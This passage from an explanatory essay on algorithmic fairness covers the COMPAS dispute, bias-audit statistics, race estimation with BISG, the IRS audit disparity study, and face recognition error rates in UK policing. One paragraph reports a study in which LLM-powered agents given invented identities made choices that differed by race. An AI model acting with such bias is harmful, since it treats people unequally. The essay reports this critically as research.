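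equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion and defended COMPAS on predictive parity. Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested at similar rates. The rate was slightly higher for Black defendants, whereas it would have been lower if the score had exaggerated their risk. The scores were also roughly calibrated by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reported that among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants were rearrested.

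Both sides' figures were right, and Chouldechova's identity explains how they could be. COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for all defendants together. If both figures had been the same for each race, the difference in base rates would still have produced false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap in false positive rates was therefore unavoidable for a score this accurate with equal precision and equal false negative rates. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again to match the white false positive rate at equal precision.

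If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not be arrested again. A longer criminal record does not fully explain the difference. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

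ProPublica also made a mistake when it assembled its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rate of new arrests for all defendants at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's dataset. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore too high, but the correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to the dispute.

### What error rates say about a decision rule

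Some critics argue that false positive rates are a poor test of discrimination because they depend on the people in each group as well as on the decision rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted their own model of violent reoffending to the Broward data, leaving out race. They then simulated detaining the riskiest 30% of defendants, using the same threshold for everyone. Among people with no new arrest for a violent crime, the rule detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. More Black defendants had previous arrests, which strongly predict new ones, so more of them had high scores.

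False positive rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. In a simulation with two groups of equal average risk, the group whose risks were more spread out had more people above the threshold and a higher false positive rate.

A false positive rate can also change even if no decision changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine prosecutors charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. If this adds 500 low-risk people to group A, none of whom are flagged or reoffend, the system still wrongly flags 100 people, but out of 1,000 who don't reoffend instead of 500. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%. By this measure group A is better off, although the new policy has harmed it.

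A high false positive rate for a group also does not prove that a model's predictions are less informative for that group. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis of violent reoffending, the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender with probability 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When they made the predictions for Black defendants steadily less informative, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once that group's probability had fallen to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

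Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. In the 2017 simulation, equalising false positive rates instead of using a single threshold, while still detaining 30% of defendants, increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. That estimate is based only on immediate effects and the assumption that every detention is equally harmful, so it leaves out any lasting damage detention does to a community.

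The same researchers point out that calibration also has weaknesses. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants will reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. An official who wants to release every white defendant uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. A bank could do something similar by scoring applicants on their postcode and ignoring their finances. Thin credit files can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

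A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a system holds one group to a harsher standard, though it measures how the harm of wrongful flags is divided between the groups. To test for a harsher standard, an auditor needs to know what information the score leaves out and whether the label is valid.

### Arrests are not offences

The argument from base rates depends heavily on the label, which in the COMPAS dispute was a new arrest, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Part of the difference in base rates could therefore reflect policing.

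The three researchers tested whether the gaps in COMPAS would disappear if the true rates of reoffending were equal. They supposed that white defendants reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants were rearrested. About 12% of the white defendants, or 294 people, would then be reoffenders whom the police never caught. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the police caught every Black reoffender and arrested nobody wrongly.

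Nobody knows what scores the 294 had, so the data give only a range for each of white defendants' error rates. On ProPublica's counts, their false positive rate would be between 5% and 29%, and their false negative rate between 37% and 60%. The rates for Black defendants would still be 45% and 28%, so both gaps would remain in every case and would grow under most assumptions.

Northpointe's defence would also be in doubt. The score's precision would be between 59% and 94% for white defendants, compared with 63% for Black defendants. If more than about 33 of the 294 uncaught reoffenders had medium or high scores, flagged Black defendants would be less likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, and COMPAS would be harsher on Black defendants by the company's own measure.

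Arrest data can also understate offending by Black people relative to offending by white people. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% and 19%) and small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%).

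Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders but only 5% of those by white offenders. Police made an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to help officers. Their data cannot separate these explanations and do not include unreported crimes.

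Arrests may thus overstate Black people's share of drug offending and understate their share of robbery and assault. COMPAS's general score covers many kinds of offence, and Florida was not one of the 16 states, so the direction of any error in Broward County is uncertain. Even if the score is equally well calibrated on arrests across racial groups, it may not be equally accurate about crime.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

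Group measures reveal little about how any particular person is treated. An agency could equalise selection rates by investigating extra members of group B at random, which would mean treating two people with almost identical records differently.

Individual fairness rules this out by requiring similar decisions for similar people. In the version that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, the difference between two people's chances of a flag can be no larger than the distance between them:

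|P(D = 1 | person 1) − P(D = 1 | person 2)| ≤ distance(person 1, person 2).

If the distance between two people is 0.05, their chances of a given outcome can differ by at most five percentage points. Someone must first define the distance for the task, which brings back most of the disagreement about fairness. Two defendants who each have three previous arrests look similar, but perhaps less so if one comes from a neighbourhood where police make many more arrests for the same behaviour.

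Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person who belongs to another group. For someone in group A with features x, it requires

P(D(A) = 1 | x, A) = P(D(B) = 1 | x, A),

where D(A) is the decision the person would get as a member of A, and D(B) the decision as a member of B. This demands more than changing the name on an application. If race affected where someone grew up, went to school or came into contact with the police, those facts must change too.

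To work out such changes, an analyst needs a causal model of how race affects each feature. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova note that analysts often cannot test these models' assumptions with the data, and that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether a decision was counterfactually fair.

### Subgroups and small samples

A system can treat races and sexes equally on average while treating Black women badly. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women. If each of the four groups has the same number of people for whom the outcome is not true, the rate is 20% for Black people, white people, women and men. Only a comparison of all four groups would reveal the difference.

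COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 were arrested again, compared with more than 60% of the men, and that a woman's 7 meant about the same risk as a man's 5. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The dispute over COMPAS focused on Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) uses ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and reports evidence of disparate impact on them.

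Testing every combination is difficult because the groups soon become too small. One of ProPublica's samples had 6,172 people. Dividing them by six racial categories, two sexes and four income bands would create 48 groups, with an average of about 129 people and far fewer in the smallest. A false positive rate is calculated only from people for whom the predicted outcome did not occur, so each group's rate would be based on even fewer people.

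Suppose a system's true false positive rate is 20% for Black women and 10% for white women, and an auditor tests it on 50 women from each group who should not be flagged. A standard test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference less than a third of the time, so most auditors using samples of this size would report "no significant difference" even though the system wrongly flags Black women twice as often. To detect the difference four times in five, the auditor would need about 200 such women from each group.

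ProPublica, for example, estimated that Native American defendants' odds of a medium or high score were about four times those of white defendants, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and new arrests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times. Because it includes 1, the difference is not significant at the 5% level, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage to a very large disadvantage.

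ProPublica also reported no significant racial difference in how the violence score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants. That sample included only 652 people newly arrested for a violent crime, so the result is weak evidence of equal performance. To support a claim that two groups fare about equally, an auditor should decide in advance the largest tolerable gap and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

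Small numbers also make the four-fifths rule erratic. If an employer hires five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.6. Hiring one more Black applicant raises it to 0.8, which passes.

Searching through many small groups creates the opposite risk, because some gaps will look large by chance. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave AI agents invented identities and compared their choices in everyday situations, with 20 agents in each group. Even if agents in six racial groups all had a 50% chance of choosing an option, the gap between the highest and lowest groups would average about 28 percentage points. Their significance test allows for this, but they could try up to four scenarios for each pairing of an activity with a trait such as race, and they did not adjust for the repeated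 attempts.

The researchers kept 506 cases from 804 pairings. If none of the pairings had a real difference, chance would have produced at most about 150 cases, so most of the 506 are probably real. The p-values do not show which ones arose by chance, and the researchers say the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such bias is.

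## Estimating gaps when race and class are not recorded

All of these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations do not record this. US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that companies offering credit cards or car loans could not require applicants to state theirs, even though the law forbade these companies to discriminate by race. They could only invite a voluntary answer for checking compliance. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not ask taxpayers for their race, and many online platforms do not ask their users.

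When race is not recorded, neither the organisation nor its regulator can calculate selection rates or error rates by race. US guidelines therefore tell bank examiners to consider substitute methods for lenders that do not report race, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

### Estimating race from names and addresses

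The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The last term is the share of a race's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the area holds three times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. Multiplying the surname percentages by these relative shares gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. Dividing each product by their sum gives a 67% chance that the person is Black and a 33% chance that the person is white.

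The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, partly because relatives often live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of Florida voters in which BISG got 15.1% of people's race wrong. BISG often classified members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white, so its errors depend on class as well as race.

### How the estimates distort a gap

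Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. In the rich one, 70 applicants belong to race A and 30 to race B. In the poor one, the numbers are reversed. An analyst who knows only the addresses could assign everyone to the most likely race, which puts the whole rich neighbourhood in A and the whole poor one in B. The analyst could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B.

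The table shows A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points. The first two lending policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

| Share of applicants approved | True gap | Using the likeliest race | Using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area: everyone. Poor area: nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
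| Rich area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning each person the most likely race overstates the gap every time here, because it compares neighbourhoods instead of races. It counts members of B in the rich area as A, and most of them got loans. It also counts members of A in the poor area as B, and most of them did not get loans.

Weighting avoids that mistake but treats neighbours of different races as equally likely to get a loan. For each group, the error in the estimated approval rate is

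error = −(average covariance within areas between group membership and approval) / (group's share of all applicants).

The covariance is positive if A's members do better than their neighbours in B, so weighting understates the gap in that case and overstates it if they do worse.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated applicants' race from their area alone, then compared the results with those based on recorded race. Assigning each applicant a race overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated it, because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Counting only people whose estimated race was at least 90% certain increased the overstatement and left out 63% of applicants.

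US regulators used BISG in a case that cost a car-loan company $98 million, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. But *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reviews studies that found both overestimates and underestimates. In one study of small-business lending, cited by *STRATA*, such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

### Bounds on the true gap

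*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine the gap. Under the third policy in the table, the lender approves 77 people in the rich area and 23 in the poor one. B must have received at least 7 of the loans in the rich area, because A has only 70 applicants there. B could have received as many as 30 loans in the rich area and all 23 in the poor one. The gap could therefore be anything from 86 points in A's favour to 6 points in B's.

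Narrowing such a range takes further assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) corrects the estimates by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. This assumption would fail if, for example, a surname also carried information about class. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives a formula for the error that arises when outcomes depend on surname as well as race.

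Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, use two estimates that can enclose the true gap. One uses weights. The other fits a straight line to people's audit outcomes and their probability of being Black, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a person, B be 1 if the person is Black, and b be the estimated probability that B is 1. If those probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample

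weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they tend to be poorer.

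To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter register, which includes race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole.

### Who the IRS audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. They estimated race from first names, surnames and census block groups, which typically contain 600 to 3,000 people. The weighted estimate of the audit rate is 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The line estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. On these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

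Over 70% of the gap came from a difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes that can exceed the tax they owe. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants but 0.31% of other taxpayers. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the share from the difference among claimants between 32% and 83%.

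Software selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns without using race or the taxpayer's location. To find out why the gap still arose, the researchers used about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which revealed errors among people the IRS would not normally have audited. They then simulated different ways of selecting the same share of EITC claimants.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
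|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all taxes | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of all taxes | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS cannot know the true amounts before an audit, but including them in the analysis separates the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors. Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underpaid tax reverses the gap. The choice of target had a large effect on who was selected, as it did with the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

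The two targets find different mistakes. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. An estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns had an error of this kind, compared with 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes to this gap, because an unmarried person cannot claim a partner's child, even while helping to support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest underpayments mostly came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid business income and so appeared poor enough for the credit.

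Prediction errors probably widened the gap further. The birth records the IRS used to check claims were more often missing the father's identity for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Targeting all underpaid tax would also find more money. The predictive model with that target found an average underpayment of $10,164 per audit, compared with $5,952 for the model that targeted credits. But it costs the IRS about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and only $23 to audit any other EITC return. Changing the target would raise total audit costs roughly tenfold for the same number of audits, although the extra underpayment found would far exceed the extra cost.

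The choice of target matters for class as well as race. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a spike in audit rates among people with very low incomes, which almost disappears without EITC-related audits. These audits can be hard on poor households because the IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit ends and may deny the credit if the taxpayer does not reply. But class does not fully explain the racial gap, since Black taxpayers appear to face more audits than others across the income range.

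In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised fewer audits focused on the EITC and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA, 2025), reports that the main division handling these audits started 86,521 in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model, filled in some of the missing parental records and planned trials of two machine-learning models, one focused on business expenses.

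The inspector general criticised the agency for setting no target for reducing the racial gap. Cutting the number of audits does not necessarily make selection more equal. If the IRS halved the audit rate for every group, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to be audited. In fiscal 2025, after heavy staff losses, the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers.

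### Poor areas and poor people

The IRS at least knows people's reported incomes. Analysts without income data often use the average income or poverty rate of a person's neighbourhood instead, which misclassifies many people because rich and poor households live in the same areas.

Suppose two areas have 1,000 residents each, with 400 poor people in the first and 100 in the second. An analyst who labels everyone in the first area poor, and no one in the second, is wrong about 600 people in the first and misses the 100 poor people in the second, who are a fifth of all the poor people.

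Suppose a bank approves 50% of poor applicants and 80% of others, wherever they live. The true gap is 30 percentage points, but if everyone applies, the approval rates are 68% in the first area and 77% in the second, so the analyst finds a gap of only 9 points. If the bank instead ignores income and approves 60% of applicants in the first area and 80% in the second, the analyst finds a gap of 20 points, but the gap between poor people and others is only 8. A neighbourhood measure can show whether a bank treats areas differently, but it is an unreliable substitute for individual income.

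Individual records can also be wrong. Some EITC claimants in the tax study looked poor only because they had concealed their business income.

### Asking people directly

The best argument for collecting race data is that estimates are hard to check without it. Chen and colleagues could measure the errors in their mortgage estimates only because applicants had stated their race. Estimates can also fail almost entirely for some groups. In the Florida study, BISG missed 99% of the people in the category "Other". The US proposal to drop race from the 2030 census would make estimation harder, since BISG depends on census tables of race by surname.

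However, an organisation that holds people's race can misuse it or leak it. Some people will also decline to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If a lender approves half of its Black applicants, but 80% of those approved and only 40% of those rejected have stated their race, the approval rate will appear to be 67%. Asking before the decision reduces this problem but does not remove it.

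Not asking gives people only limited privacy, however, because BISG can still assign them a probable race.

Researchers can measure a gap without giving race data to the people or software making the decisions. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to the voter register in a separate, secured system and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. A lender could similarly ask a sample of applicants about their race, education and income, and have a separate team use the answers to correct its estimates for everyone else. This seems better than collecting nothing or requiring everyone to answer, provided the sample resembles the other applicants. Elzayn and colleagues could match only 47% of the North Carolina records, so their sample might also have been unrepresentative. They reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the US population and repeated the check in six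 other states, with similar results.

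## Errors in face recognition and their use by police

Researchers who test face recognition can avoid missing race data by recruiting volunteers who state their ethnicity. Police use the technology mainly in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and software compares it with a database of known faces. Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find.

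### From a photograph to a list of candidates

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, face recognition software finds the face in a picture, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score. The template is a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. A common way to compute the score is to multiply two vectors number by number and add up the results. If the vectors had only two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and either vector compared with itself would score 1.

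Developers train the software to produce similar vectors for two pictures of the same person and different vectors for pictures of different people. If the training works less well for one group, the vectors of its members lie closer together, and the software will wrongly match some of them with each other at a threshold that separates other people. Each product has its own similarity scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one cannot be compared with 0.8 in another.

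The software lists the images that score above the threshold as candidates, with the highest score first. Police in the UK run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Under police rules, a match counts as intelligence rather than evidence, so officers must look for other evidence before they act.

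### Measures of error

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A search makes one comparison for every image in the database, so even a tiny false match rate can produce many wrong candidates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and the database holds N images,

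FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a false match rate of one in ten million, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 1.8% for a database of 180,000 images and 85% for one of 19 million.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, lowers both the TPIR and the false positive rate, so police get fewer wrong candidates but miss more of the people they are looking for.

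To summarise how unequal an error rate is across several groups, the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With the usual correction for a small number of groups, it is

Gini = (average difference between two groups' rates) / (2 × average rate).

It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group.

### Early tests in the United States

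In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The systems misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of light-skinned men. The study drew wide attention to bias in software that analyses faces. But it did not test whether the systems could match two pictures of the same person, so its figures are not error rates for police searches.

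In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches, in which photographs of two different people are judged to show the same person, differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. The rate of failing to match two photographs of the same person usually differed by less than a factor of three. False match rates tended to be highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European faces. Several algorithms developed in China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data are part of the cause.

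Even in the top-performing system in March 2025, the false positive rate among West African women older than 65 was 358 times the rate among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites this figure in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

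That ratio compares two groups at the extremes, and its practical effect depends on the rates themselves. If the men's false match rate were one in a billion, a search of 180,000 images would return a wrong candidate for 0.02% of the men and 6% of the women. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the ratio would be the same, but wrong candidates would be rare for everyone.

### The test of the UK police database

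The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software made by the German company Cognitec and used in the Police National Database. The 401 volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets, including 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. The laboratory searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photographs, which showed equal numbers of white, Black and Asian women and men.

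When the volunteer's own photograph was in the reference set, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates when the right person is absent. The laboratory therefore tested several thresholds and ran another 3,914 searches without the volunteer's photograph in the set. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The table converts the results into wrong candidates per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the set, and misses per 10,000 searches for people who are.

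| | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 40 |
| Right person missed, threshold 0.8 | 130 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 110 |
| Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right person missed, threshold 0.9 | 870 | 210 | 1,310 | 990 | 1,700 |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the share of people the software found differed by race, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A miss can leave a crime unsolved, though it does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

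The size of the gap in false positives is uncertain. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. The measured rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people, but the software returned so few wrong candidates for white people that the true ratio could easily be much higher or lower. It is much clearer that the rate for Black women is several percentage points higher than the rate for white people.

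These results also show that the Gini coefficient can make a threshold look fairer even when the gap between groups is larger. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 widened the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white people from about 5 percentage points to 39. At 0.7, the software returned a wrong candidate in 51% of searches for Black people and 12% of those for white people. Yet the Gini coefficient for the white, Asian and Black rates fell from 0.57 to 0.37. At 0.9 the coefficient is undefined, because the average rate is zero.

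How far police can trust a match also depends on how often the people they search for are in the database. If only one in ten were, and the test's rates at 0.8 applied, police running 10,000 searches for Black suspects would find the right person 992 times and get only wrong candidates 495 times, so a third of the apparent matches would be wrong. The same number of searches for white suspects would find the right person 987 times and return only wrong candidates about 4 times. If half the Black suspects were in the database, about 5% of their apparent matches would be wrong.

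### Who bears a false match

A false match can make someone in the database a suspect because they look like the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also examined who appeared as the top wrong candidate. For one calculation, it used a threshold of 0.7 and weighted the searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales.

| | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates |
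|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the searches instead covered all six groups equally, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates. So who the police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the software does. In South Wales, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan with a mobile device in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

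If the 19 million images in the real database have the same demographic make-up as recent arrests, it has about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test set and more than 400 times as many of white men. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so the false positive rate would probably rise most for white men in searches of the real database. The test is good evidence that the software confuses two Black women more readily than two white men, but it does not show how often either happens in police searches.

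### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The council learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. It ordered a higher threshold for matches, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, although its own documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

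The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of people correctly found only from 99% to 92%. But that test used sharp pictures, and blurred footage gives lower scores even for the right person, so police may have lost many more correct matches. To weigh this loss against the reduction in bias, the council would have needed to check how many of a sample of the removed matches were correct, and Wilding and Boffey's account does not include such a count.

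The council and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. However, the government's *Summary* reports that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

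Police inspectors later counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. The earlier figure was 56%, but the two counts may use different definitions.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known about the problem either. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

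### Live cameras and the size of the watchlist

In live face recognition, a false match can lead police to stop a passer-by who is not on any list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one live system on video of volunteers who had each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. The watchlist had 180,000 faces, far more than police normally use.

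| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | FPIR, Black people | FPIR, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The differences between groups were statistically significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55. The three people with false alerts at 55 were a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. With so few cases, the result at 55 is weak evidence that the groups fare equally, but better evidence that false alerts are rare at this threshold.

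When false alerts are rare, their number rises in proportion to the size of the watchlist:

FPIR with c × N faces ≈ c × FPIR with N faces.

At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expects one for every 57,000. An estimated 38,000 people passed the cameras during one eight-hour deployment on Oxford Street in London. A crowd of that size would produce about seven false alerts with the longer list and probably one or none with the shorter.

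A shorter watchlist reduces the number of false alerts without changing the ratio between groups. At a threshold of 50, the expected false-alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and 1 in 3,700 with one of 1,800. Police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory calls the system inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. This standard limits the rate for the worst-affected group, but a system can meet it even if nearly all the false alerts involve Black people.

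An error rate can be low per face scanned but much higher per arrest. In a Western Australian trial reported by Bot Mutiny, police scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one per 153,000 faces and one per 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

Face recognition can lead to unequal treatment even when every alert is correct. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of live face recognition after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than members of other ethnic groups. If a system recognises wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people, a larger share of the wanted Black people will be stopped.

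### Wrongful arrests

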